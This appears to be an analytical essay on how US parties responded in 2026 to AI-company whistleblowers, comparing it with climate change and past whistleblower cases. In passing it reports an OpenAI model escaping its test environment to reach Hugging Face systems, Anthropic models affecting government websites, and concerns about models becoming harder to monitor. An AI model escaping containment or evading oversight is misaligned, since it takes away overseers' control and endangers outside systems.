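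Some Democrats used the warning to criticize Republicans. Joe Morelle of New York said the party "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing" for four years. But many Democrats spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won a majority, so they were not treating it as an emergency either. The top Democrat on one congressional committee told Solender of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of the people who make them. The lawmaker spoke only anonymously, perhaps because doubting Coxon in public had become awkward for a Democrat.

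Coxon's next official audience was also in a Democratic city. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the Democratic speaker of the New York City Council, had asked him to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of the big AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI safeguards, and Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

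### Trump's comparison with the Ukraine affair

On 14 September Trump answered the warnings in a series of Truth Social posts. In one, he asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He then wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX, no different from" the Russia investigation, the Ukraine affair and his two impeachments, all of which he blamed on foul play by his opponents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presents this post alongside Johnson's milder warning from the day before that Congress should "not smother American innovation". *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes another of the posts in its headline.

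Trump gave a clear party cue when he told people who had stood by him in 2019 that they were being asked to fall for the same trick again. Conservative media repeated the message. *Trump* (Clark, 2026), published on the site RedState that day, made the comparison with the Russia and impeachment affairs in its headline.

The comparison does not fit the facts well. Trump's own White House published the record that confirmed most of the central allegation about Ukraine. That complaint accused him personally, whereas Coxon accused AI companies. Trump's question about regulation was about chief executives, and his post named no current or former employee. A supporter reading the post could still easily conclude that everyone who warned about AI belonged to one scheme.

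Solender had already found mostly Democrats among those demanding action three days before the post, so the post alone does not explain the split in Congress. But Republicans may have been taking their cue from Trump's opposition to AI regulation, which was well known by then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Trump also described talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China, and David Sacks, co-chair of his council of science advisers, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down.

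The administration's actions were less dismissive than Trump's posts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that Biden created in 2023, was already testing some of the companies' models. Trump met AI executives in late September, and by October a government AI task force was working out how companies should report safety incidents.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

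On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust", saying that an investigation had found they broke its rules on sensitive information, and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported that the researchers believed OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

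Much of the dispute began when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI investigated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact with METR. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another outside safety group.

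Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side to the bodies that oversee safety at the company:

- Korbak tried to follow the rules on outside contacts, which OpenAI was still writing during the investigation.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies over keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of trouble. He took out sensitive details before sharing material, and senior managers knew about the work.
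- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.
- None of the three leaked to The Information, a technology news site, the story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

Outsiders cannot check either account without seeing the messages and the company's findings. The researchers accept that they had the outside contacts and the email access, but dispute whether the rules of the time forbade what they did. In the letter, they complain less about retaliation than about rules that changed without notice and left colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule and still frightened its safety staff. The researchers' use of disappearing messages looks bad, but many people use them routinely, and it does not show what the messages contained.

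It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers when OpenAI fired them. They say they were talking to outsiders as part of their jobs, which is different from reporting wrongdoing. Their letter does meet the definition, because in it they warned people who could act that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its models.

Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". Casar, who had also announced the bill to pause advanced AI, led the letter. It put 11 sets of questions to OpenAI and requested answers by 13 November. The signatories asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why sharing it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information, and to keep the company's pause on its most capable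 models until independent oversight existed.

The lawmakers also relied on other insiders, citing a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. This allegation is stronger than any in the dispute over the firings because it describes a specific warning and refusal, followed by an accident of the kind the employees had feared.

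No Republican signed the letter, which went out five days before the midterm elections, while the House was in recess. Members of Congress often write such letters with colleagues from their own party, so the lack of Republican signatures is weak evidence that Republicans sided with OpenAI. But voters who saw the headline would have seen only Democrats defending the fired researchers.

### The Axios report and the demands that followed

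On 24 November Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought that engineers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The number of sources makes the report harder to dismiss, but nobody voiced these fears on the record, so readers had to trust Axios to have chosen its sources well.

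The next day several Democrats demanded new restrictions, Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona said that people inside the companies were "sounding the alarm" and called for safeguards and for independent examiners to work in them. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said Congress had to act. Sanders again asked for a halt to advanced AI development. Schatz called waiting until next year indefensible, a criticism that also applies to the Democrats who had talked in September about acting in 2027.

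Mills's article was about Democrats and quoted no Republican, so it doesn't show that Republicans said nothing. She wrote that the subject was gaining ground among Democratic leaders before the 2028 presidential election, and that losing control of AI might become a defining issue in the party's primary. If Democratic candidates compete to be the toughest on AI companies, people will hear insiders' warnings in Democratic campaign speeches and could come to see those warnings as partisan, even if no Republican ever attacks an insider.

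### Republicans who want safeguards

On the day of Trump's hoax posts, John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was asked about the most advanced AI models and said, "Guardrails there make sense to me." Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, treated this as a disagreement with the president. Within four days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). That is a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, but few of them openly contradict Trump.

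Republicans and Democrats had also been writing AI bills together, in some cases before Coxon resigned:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation bill | Hawley | Blumenthal | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Kill-switch bill | Moran | Lieu | Require a shutdown switch that a human controls |
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte | Lori Trahan | Regulate AI comprehensively |
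| Testing bill | Ted Cruz, Thune | Amy Klobuchar | Let regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk |

The last row is the least certain because it depends on the report in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. If the report is correct, this would be a striking change, since Cruz had spent the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI.

Many of these Republicans talked about attacks rather than extinction. Hawley and Blumenthal justified their request for a vote by citing AI agents that had hacked into public websites. Senator Todd Young of Indiana warned of AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). Republicans may therefore be more receptive to an insider who reports that a model can break into a power company than to one who reports a colleague's estimate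 of the odds of human extinction.

None of this became law. Thune supported guardrails in general terms, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, which requires support from both parties, and Johnson then has to allow a House vote.

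### Executives' warnings and employees' disclosures

Many of the Republicans who scoffed at the warnings did so because they distrusted the companies. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans on Capitol Hill saw the apocalyptic talk as a money grab, and that they trusted the technology but not the largest AI companies. Raw Story is a left-leaning site that often mocks Republicans, but the suspicion it described has some basis. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when their chief executives said that their models were dangerous and needed independent testing. Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

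Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, saw another advantage for the companies in talking about future extinction, because it is more comfortable for them than talking about data centres, surveillance or the use of AI in weapons, which is already killing people. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. Those facts count in the companies' favour, though a company can both believe in a danger and profit from talking about it.

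By Bayes' rule, a warning is weak evidence if the speaker would have given it whether or not it was true. This applies much more to an executive with shares to sell than to Coxon, who gave up his equity, or Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million. An executive who says that AI is dangerous usually adds that a responsible company, such as the executive's own, should build it. Coxon argued that his company was not being responsible. The Associated Press noted that the companies used Coxon's post to advertise their caution, so an insider's accusation can help the accused.

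A sceptical senator might reasonably wonder whether some AI company insiders are informing on the industry or lobbying for part of it. Hubinger criticised Anthropic while holding a senior job there. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on "pacing" the development of advanced AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), drawing on Axios, described a small group of researchers who push executives towards government oversight and complicate the companies' relations with Washington.

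Politicians from both parties complained about AI executives. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, told Curi (2026) that it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said people could not trust billionaires to keep them safe. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money and Trump's closeness to "tech billionaires".

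Republicans and Democrats both distrusted AI executives but drew opposite conclusions. Moreno complained that Amodei was exaggerating the danger, which is a reason to ignore him, while Khanna complained that people like Altman were too relaxed about it, which is a reason to regulate them. Someone who shares Khanna's view will welcome a whistleblower from inside the company, but someone who shares Moreno's may dismiss the whistleblower as another alarmist, even if the whistleblower is accusing Amodei.

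### The bill to protect AI whistleblowers

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the Senate on 15 May 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists six cosponsors. Four were Democrats, including Chris Coons, Klobuchar and Schatz, and two were Republicans, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Counting Grassley, the bill had four Democratic and three Republican sponsors.

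The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal workers already have this protection, but Sayidali and colleagues found that private employees who raise AI safety concerns mostly do not. They cite the case of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, so a law that leaves the whole burden of proof on the employee would not help much.

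Senator Grassley, the bill's Republican sponsor, argues in his office's *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage employees from going to the government or Congress. A Republican who thinks Coxon is wrong can still accept this argument, because it doesn't depend on whether AI could kill everyone. Senator Coons's office (2025) listed endorsements from whistleblower groups and from organisations that campaign for AI regulation. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups later wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee handling the bill, to ask for his support.

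By June 2026 the committee had not acted on the bill. Only one of its 23 members, the Republican Hawley, had cosponsored it. The ten Democrats and Sanders, an independent, had not. A Republican chairman decides what the committee takes up, but Democrats who cared strongly could have cosponsored the bill, so indifference in both parties explains the delay better than Republican hostility does.

That June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An amendment becomes law only if it survives negotiations between the two chambers, where party leaders can drop it without anyone voting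 against it.

### State laws

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote California's SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, signed it in September 2025. The law protects some AI whistleblowers, but its threshold is much higher than the one in Grassley's bill. It protects safety disclosures only if they concern a "catastrophic" risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had also narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

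Democrats hold large enough majorities in California's legislature to pass laws without Republican votes, so the passage of SB 53 shows what Democrats were willing to accept but very little about Republicans. It does not show that Democrats were united behind whistleblowers, because they agreed to the late amendments, and in 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill that also protected whistleblowers.

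A US Senate vote in July 2025 is a better guide to both parties. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a measure Cruz had championed, which would have discouraged states from regulating AI. The margin exaggerates Republican unity, because Cruz himself voted to remove the measure once it was clearly going to fail. But Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the whistleblower bill, had led the effort to remove it.

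The question came up again in 2026, and again it did not divide politicians along party lines. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte, a California Republican, that would override state AI laws for three years. Sayidali and colleagues say the draft also contains whistleblower protections. Its effect on insiders in California would depend on whether those protections were stronger than SB 53's, and on whether SB 53's whistleblower section counted as an AI law that the draft would override.

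### Whom the insiders accused

None of the AI company insiders accused a politician of wrongdoing, whereas the Ukraine complainant accused a sitting president of using his office against a political rival.

| Disclosure | Accused | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter and resignations, 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Schatz and others questioned OpenAI, and Blumenthal held a hearing | Grassley questioned OpenAI, and Hawley joined Blumenthal's hearing |
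| Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic and its competitors | Dozens called for action, and one senior member privately disagreed | A handful called for action, leaders showed no urgency and Trump called such fears a hoax |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | OpenAI | Twenty House members wrote to Altman | None signed the letter |
| Axios's sources, November 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Senators demanded restrictions the next day | Mills quoted none |

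Strictly speaking, none of these disclosures favored either party. Politicians made them partisan when Morelle blamed Republicans for inaction and Trump put AI warnings on the same list as his impeachments.

From top to bottom, the table seems to show Republicans dropping out. Partisan coding could explain this, but there are only four cases, and the insiders' requests also changed. In 2024 they wanted the right to speak, which Republicans could support without giving anything up. Coxon wanted to pause AI development, which Trump regards as the engine of the American economy. Democrats were also in opposition in 2026, and opposition parties tend to demand action they don't have to deliver. Nobody can separate these explanations until insiders speak out under a Democratic president.

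Republicans do not seem to have been simply protecting their friends, since Coxon accused Anthropic, a company that the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using. If politicians sided with whistleblowers whenever the accused was an opponent, Republicans should have been quoting Coxon. Instead, Trump dismissed the warning, and Moreno treated Amodei as part of the panic. The parties divided over the person accused in 2019, but they seem to have divided over the remedy in 2026, because agreeing with Coxon meant agreeing that the government should restrain AI.

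A different disclosure about Anthropic might have had the opposite reception. Amodei attended Trump's late September gathering without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. The company says it briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete, but one official told Curi, "They were hiding the ball." An employee who reported the incidents first would have been accusing Anthropic of withholding information from the Trump administration.

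## What would follow if AI safety disclosures became partisan

Majorities of both parties worry about AI and want safety rules, so AI insiders do not yet face an audience as divided as the Ukraine complainant's. That could change if Democrats keep championing the insiders' warnings and Trump keeps calling such fears a hoax. The split could develop slowly, as it did over climate change, where the parties drifted apart across roughly two decades. It could also happen quickly, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Trump turned one scientist's complaint into a party matter within a day.

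### How climate change became partisan

As late as 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, campaigned on a plan to cap greenhouse gas emissions. But Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) tried to find out why in *Party Cues in the News*.

Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986 to 2014. They used software to measure possible causes in news coverage, including cues from each party's politicians. Scepticism rose and fell with those cues, especially the Democratic ones, and Republican voters showed the same pattern. They call this a backlash, arguing that Republicans grew more doubtful partly because Democratic politicians were telling the country to worry.

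If Democrats' statements caused the doubt, the statements must have come first, and researchers can check this more closely with quarterly figures than with yearly ones. But that order would not prove causation, because something else could have driven both. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal, for example, attributed much of the fall in public concern about the climate to the recession that began in 2007. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a cue and when, which settles the order, but this one tested only a brief exposure among online volunteers.

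Republicans also follow their own leaders. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, compared otherwise similar electorates by looking at close elections for governor, where luck largely decides the winner. A Republican victory made Republican residents 11 to 16 points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between polls and news coverage. It is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's finding, because voters can move towards their own leaders and away from the other party's at the same time.

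Other writers blame a long campaign by industry and conservative groups to mislead the public. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula answer that there is "relatively little evidence" that the campaign directly reached or meaningfully influenced the public. Both explanations could still be true if the campaign worked indirectly, with industry persuading politicians and voters then taking their cue from those politicians.

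Conservatives also doubt evolution, but apparently for different reasons. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Conservatives seem to have learned climate scepticism from political debate and their views on evolution elsewhere. Opinion on AI is more like opinion on climate change in that most people's views of AI are recent and come largely from the news.

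If the backlash theory is right, Democrats can make an insider's warning less believable to Republicans by repeating it loudly, even if the insider says nothing partisan and no Republican leader attacks it.

The comparison with AI has several weaknesses:

- Climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that people were warming the planet. AI researchers disagree about whether AI could kill everyone, so a Republican who doubts it isn't necessarily following a party cue.
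- Limits on emissions threatened oil and coal companies with long-standing Republican allies. AI companies have no such settled home, and the Trump administration has fought with Anthropic.
- AI executives have themselves warned that their products could be catastrophic, so doubt about the warnings can come from distrust of the companies as well as from party loyalty.
- Climate opinion shifted over decades, and the polls on AI danger cover less than two years.

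People dispute the remedies for both climate change and AI risk. In experiments, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that Republicans accepted climate science more readily when the proposed solution relied on the free market rather than regulation. An insider who pairs a warning with a demand to halt AI development might lose listeners who would have accepted the warning alone.

### Rick Bright's complaint during the pandemic

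Rick Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the federal agency that develops vaccines and treatments for emergencies. In early 2020 he resisted efforts to promote hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump was recommending for COVID-19. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021), he disclosed concerns about the drug's safety and effectiveness, and about the influence of political and industrial interests on his agency. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then moved him to a post at the National Institutes of Health where he supervised nobody.

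Bright filed a whistleblower complaint on 5 May 2020. The next day Trump called him "a disgruntled employee who's trying to help the Democrats win an election", Michigan Public reported. Someone who knew only that remark could assign Bright to a political side without reading anything about the drug.

Two days later Bright's lawyers said that the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals against federal employees, had found "reasonable grounds" to believe that HHS had punished him. They also noted that he had recently received an "outstanding" performance review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Investigators say whistleblower Rick Bright may have faced retaliation from Trump* (2020). His lawyers are not neutral sources, but Representative Michael Burgess of Texas, a Republican critic of the hearing, confirmed that the office had recommended Bright's temporary reinstatement.

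A Democratic-led House health subcommittee held the hearing on 14 May. Michigan Public's *Ousted Scientist Says His Pandemic Warnings Were Dismissed As 'Commotion'* (2020) reported Bright's warning that without a stronger federal response the country faced its "darkest winter in modern history". Burgess, in *This Pandemic Is About the Public Health of Our Nation*, called the hearing "premature and a disservice to the investigation". He argued that such hearings normally happen under oath in the oversight subcommittee, after an investigation. Rev's *Dr. Rick Bright Testimony Transcript* also records his objection that CNN had reported on 23 April, twelve days before there was a complaint, that the chairwoman planned to call Bright.

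Burgess had a fair point about procedure, but doctors would have been deciding whether to prescribe the drug while a full investigation went on. The Democrats' haste also made it easier for Trump's supporters to see the complaint as a campaign event.

Not all Republicans responded as Trump did. In *Opening Statement of Republican Leader Greg Walden*, Walden (2020), the senior Republican on the full committee, defended Congress's pandemic preparations as bipartisan and reminded Bright that he had helped write the relevant law. Walden also called the allegations "serious" and said they deserved an investigation, according to Mediaite's *GOP Congressman Says Whistleblower Dr. Bright’s ‘Serious’ Allegations ‘Deserve an Investigation’*. KFF Health News' *Ousted Vaccine Official Testifies That ‘Lives Were Lost’* reported that at the White House that day, Trump again called Bright disgruntled and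 Alex Azar, the health secretary, said that "everything he is complaining about was achieved".

HHS and Bright settled the retaliation claim in August 2021, after Joe Biden had become president. A settlement is not a finding that HHS retaliated. But researchers could test his warning about the drug separately, and large trials found that it did not help people in hospital with COVID-19.

His case is a poor match for the AI disclosures of 2026 in two ways. He accused the administration, so his complaint was uncongenial to Republicans in the strict sense, whereas Coxon and the others accused companies. He was also a federal employee, with a law to protect him and an office to investigate his complaint. A closer AI equivalent would be a scientist at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who reported that officials had ignored a dangerous test result.

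### Two parties of equal size

A partisan dispute can ruin a bill's chances without changing overall national opinion. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and half of each believes an insider's disclosure. If belief then rises to 75% in Party A and falls to 25% in Party B, the national figure remains (75 + 25) ÷ 2 = 50%. But belief has halved in Party B, whose votes a bill may need to reach 60 in the Senate.

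Something similar happened in 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for a climate treaty. Jon Krosnick and his colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards Clinton's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

The size of a partisan gap does not reveal how much support a disclosure has lost. In these invented cases, the last two gaps are identical:

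| What happens | Party A believes | Party B believes | Whole country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dispute | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Belief rises in A and falls in B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50 |
| Belief rises in A only | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 25 |
| Belief falls in B only | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 25 |

The pandemic produced a gap of the third kind. Pew Research Center (2020) found that the share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in medical scientists rose from 37% in January 2019 to 53% in spring 2020. The Republican share did not change measurably, going from 32% to 31%. The gap grew from 5 points to 22, but a Republican senator who wanted to help medical scientists still had about as many sympathetic voters as before.

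If concern about AI grew among Democrats and stayed level among Republicans, headlines about a widening divide would be accurate but misleading. The worrying case would be a fall in concern among Republicans, or among Democrats if a future Democratic president came under attack.

### Four likely effects

The best-supported effect of partisanship is on whether people believe a claim. Researchers have shown this effect for climate change, and Kim found that unwelcome evidence about a health law was about half as persuasive in a hostile context. The effect remains a conjecture for AI. As a rough illustration, 61% of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos in October 2026 that they wanted stricter AI regulation. A drop as large as the one Meyer found would reduce that to between 45% and 50%, and Republican lawmakers could no longer say that most of their voters wanted stricter rules.

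People might also become less willing to protect the insider. Marist's 2019 poll found a partisan gap of at least 61 points over whether to name the Ukraine complainant, though researchers have not shown that party loyalty caused it. A similar split over AI insiders is conjecture. The two parties' nearly equal support for a whistleblower law is evidence against one at present, but that support might not extend to a named person.

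Insiders may also change where they take their disclosures, as some have in real cases. Bright's lawyers first said he would complain to both the HHS inspector general and the Office of Special Counsel. The Intercept (2020) reported that after Trump removed the inspector general, they filed only with the Office of Special Counsel. The Ukraine complainant contacted the staff of a Democratic-led committee, and the IRS agents testified to Republican-led ones. In both cases, the disclosure helped the party that led the committee.

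The majority party decides what a committee investigates, so anyone with a complaint about the president will get a quicker hearing from a House that the other party controls. These cases therefore don't show that the insiders chose their audience for partisan reasons. If AI safety disclosures came to be seen as partisan, insiders might turn to Democratic committees and newspapers with mostly Democratic readers, though this is conjecture. Their choice of venue would then be another partisan cue, giving Republicans who had never heard of them a reason for doubt.

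Finally, other insiders might stay silent. A third of the federal employees surveyed in late 2019 said that Trump's attacks on the Ukraine complainant had made them less likely to report wrongdoing, but nobody has measured whether they reported less. Any similar effect on AI employees is conjecture, and partisanship could instead encourage disclosure. An employee who expects one party's lawmakers to defend them may speak more freely than one who expects no help.

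Who makes disclosures could matter more than how many people do. If employees come to see disclosure as joining a party's campaign, those who dislike that party will hold back and those who support it will come forward. Even perfectly fair listeners who know this should then trust each disclosure less.

The figures from the earlier Bayes example, with its honest and partisan officials, show how much less. Take a listener who starts out 50% sure that the danger is real:

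- If the listener thinks there is a 25% chance that the insider is a partisan, belief should rise to 68%.
- If the listener thinks there is a 75% chance, belief should rise only to 54%.

In this way, a suspicion that starts out unfair could become partly justified. It is unknown how far this would happen among AI employees, since most of those who have spoken out gave reasons unrelated to any party.

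### What a party can do for a disclosure

Some advocates might accept all this and still prefer one party's strong support to polite attention from both, because partisan support can bring faster action. Bright testified nine days after filing his complaint. House Democrats opened an impeachment inquiry within a week of learning what the Ukraine complaint was about. The AI insiders of 2024 won sympathy from both parties, but the whistleblower bill that followed was still in committee two years later.

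A party that has adopted a subject will also keep returning to it. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyses speeches about climate change on the floor of Congress from 1996 to 2015 and describes an agenda that adapted to news stories and outside events, "both for better and for worse". Lawmakers who already have speeches and draft bills can move quickly when an accident makes the news. But because their agenda depends on events, their attention may fade when the news coverage does.

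Climate change is again the best test of the argument, because partisan commitment eventually produced a law. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, without a single Republican vote. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut back many of its clean energy tax credits with no Democratic votes. One party can therefore pass major policy alone, but the other can undo much of it after an election.

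Democrats passed the climate law through a budget procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement but is limited to taxes and spending. Congress could use it to fund AI testing, but probably not to make companies test their models or to stop them from firing whistleblowers. A state with a large one-party majority faces no such obstacle, which is how California could pass SB 53.

A partisan champion is therefore most useful to an insider who needs publicity quickly or whose state government can act alone, while an insider who wants a lasting federal law needs people in both parties to keep listening.

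### Critics from the accused side

The accused party's supporters might keep listening if some of its own members supported the disclosure. Republicans could dismiss Schiff as an opponent, but Grassley or Thune should be harder to dismiss. *How Do Partisans Navigate Elite Intra-group Dissent* (Filindra and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) tested how much influence such critics have.

The three experiments involved 1,379, 1,752 and 760 partisans, and the last group were all Republicans. Participants read about a governor of their own party, or the head of an Australian state government, who had abused his power. In two experiments he pardoned a party insider who had broken campaign finance laws, and in the other he ordered an investigation into the private lives of judges who had ruled against him. Participants then read that their party's leader in the state legislature (or his Australian counterpart)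 had either defended or criticised him. Some of the Republicans instead read about Trump, with Mitch McConnell, then Senate majority leader, as the defender or critic.

People generally thought criticism was the more appropriate response, even when Trump was the target. It seldom hurt the person criticised. Republicans who read that McConnell had criticised Trump were more willing to vote for Trump than those who read that McConnell had defended him (0.62 versus 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). Criticism reduced warmth towards the governor only in the story about the judges, from 0.43 to 0.38, and it did not reliably make people less willing to vote for him. The critic became more popular in that story but not in the others.

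It is unclear whether criticism really rallied participants around the leader. In the larger pardon experiment, it nearly doubled warmth towards the governor, from 0.35 to 0.64, but did not change willingness to vote for him. Warmth towards the Australian rose even more, although the American participants had no loyalty to defend. In the critical version of the governor's pardon story, he scored 0.64 and his critic 0.31, while in the critical version of the judges story the scores were almost reversed, at 0.38 and 0.62. The seriousness of the offence may explain this difference, but some participants may also have confused the two politicians. The safer conclusion is that criticism from inside the party did little harm to the leader.

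In January 2020 the two researchers also ran an experiment on the Ukraine affair itself with 190 Republicans. It used an invented Republican senator who either sided with Trump or said he would vote against him at the impeachment trial. Opinion of Trump did not change, but warmth towards the senator was 0.31 when he opposed Trump and 0.58 when he sided with him. The sample was small, and an obscure senator may be easier to punish than a party leader.

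All these experiments measured what people thought of politicians, not whether they believed an accusation. A Republican senator can support legal protection for AI whistleblowers without attacking Trump. Grassley, for example, argues for his bill by criticizing companies' confidentiality agreements. This looks like a better role for in-party allies than openly opposing Trump, but nobody has tested it.

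### Information about donors

If party cues cause the division, people might discount a cue when they learn where it came from. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) reports three experiments in which about 5,000 American partisans read a news report on a policy proposal, which was to privatise air traffic control in one experiment and to change state taxes in the other two. Some people learned only that their party supported the proposal, while others also read an allegation that lobbyists or campaign donors had influenced the party's position.

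Learning that their party supported the policy made people about 8 points more favourable to it. Adding the allegation cut that to about 4 points. The reduction appeared whether the party's position was typical or surprising, and it didn't matter much whether the influence came from companies, unions or unnamed interest groups. Among Republicans, the reduction was largest, at 12 points, when the donors were companies, but only about 200 Republicans read each version.

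People who read the allegation still expected the tax policy to have good results, so they seem to have objected mainly to how their party reached its position. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that partisans automatically defend their side.

Robison repeated the tax experiment in September 2020 with 1,027 people. The party's support shifted opinion by 12 points without the allegation and 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Robison suggests that the presidential campaign may have made people more eager to defend their party, or that they already had firmer views on taxes. Averaged over all four experiments, the allegation still roughly halved the effect, but the 2020 result matters here because insiders' warnings also became prominent during an election season.

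AI companies and investors spend heavily on politics, so accurate reports of their donations might make voters less likely to follow a politician who opposes regulation. The effect would depend on who made the criticism, which Robison's articles attributed to watchdog groups or a non-partisan analyst. If a Democratic senator made the same charge, Republicans would hear it as a message from the opposing party. Opponents of regulation can also point to financial motives, as some Republicans already do when they call the companies' warnings a money grab.

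### Messages tried on conservatives and liberals

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments about AI on small groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

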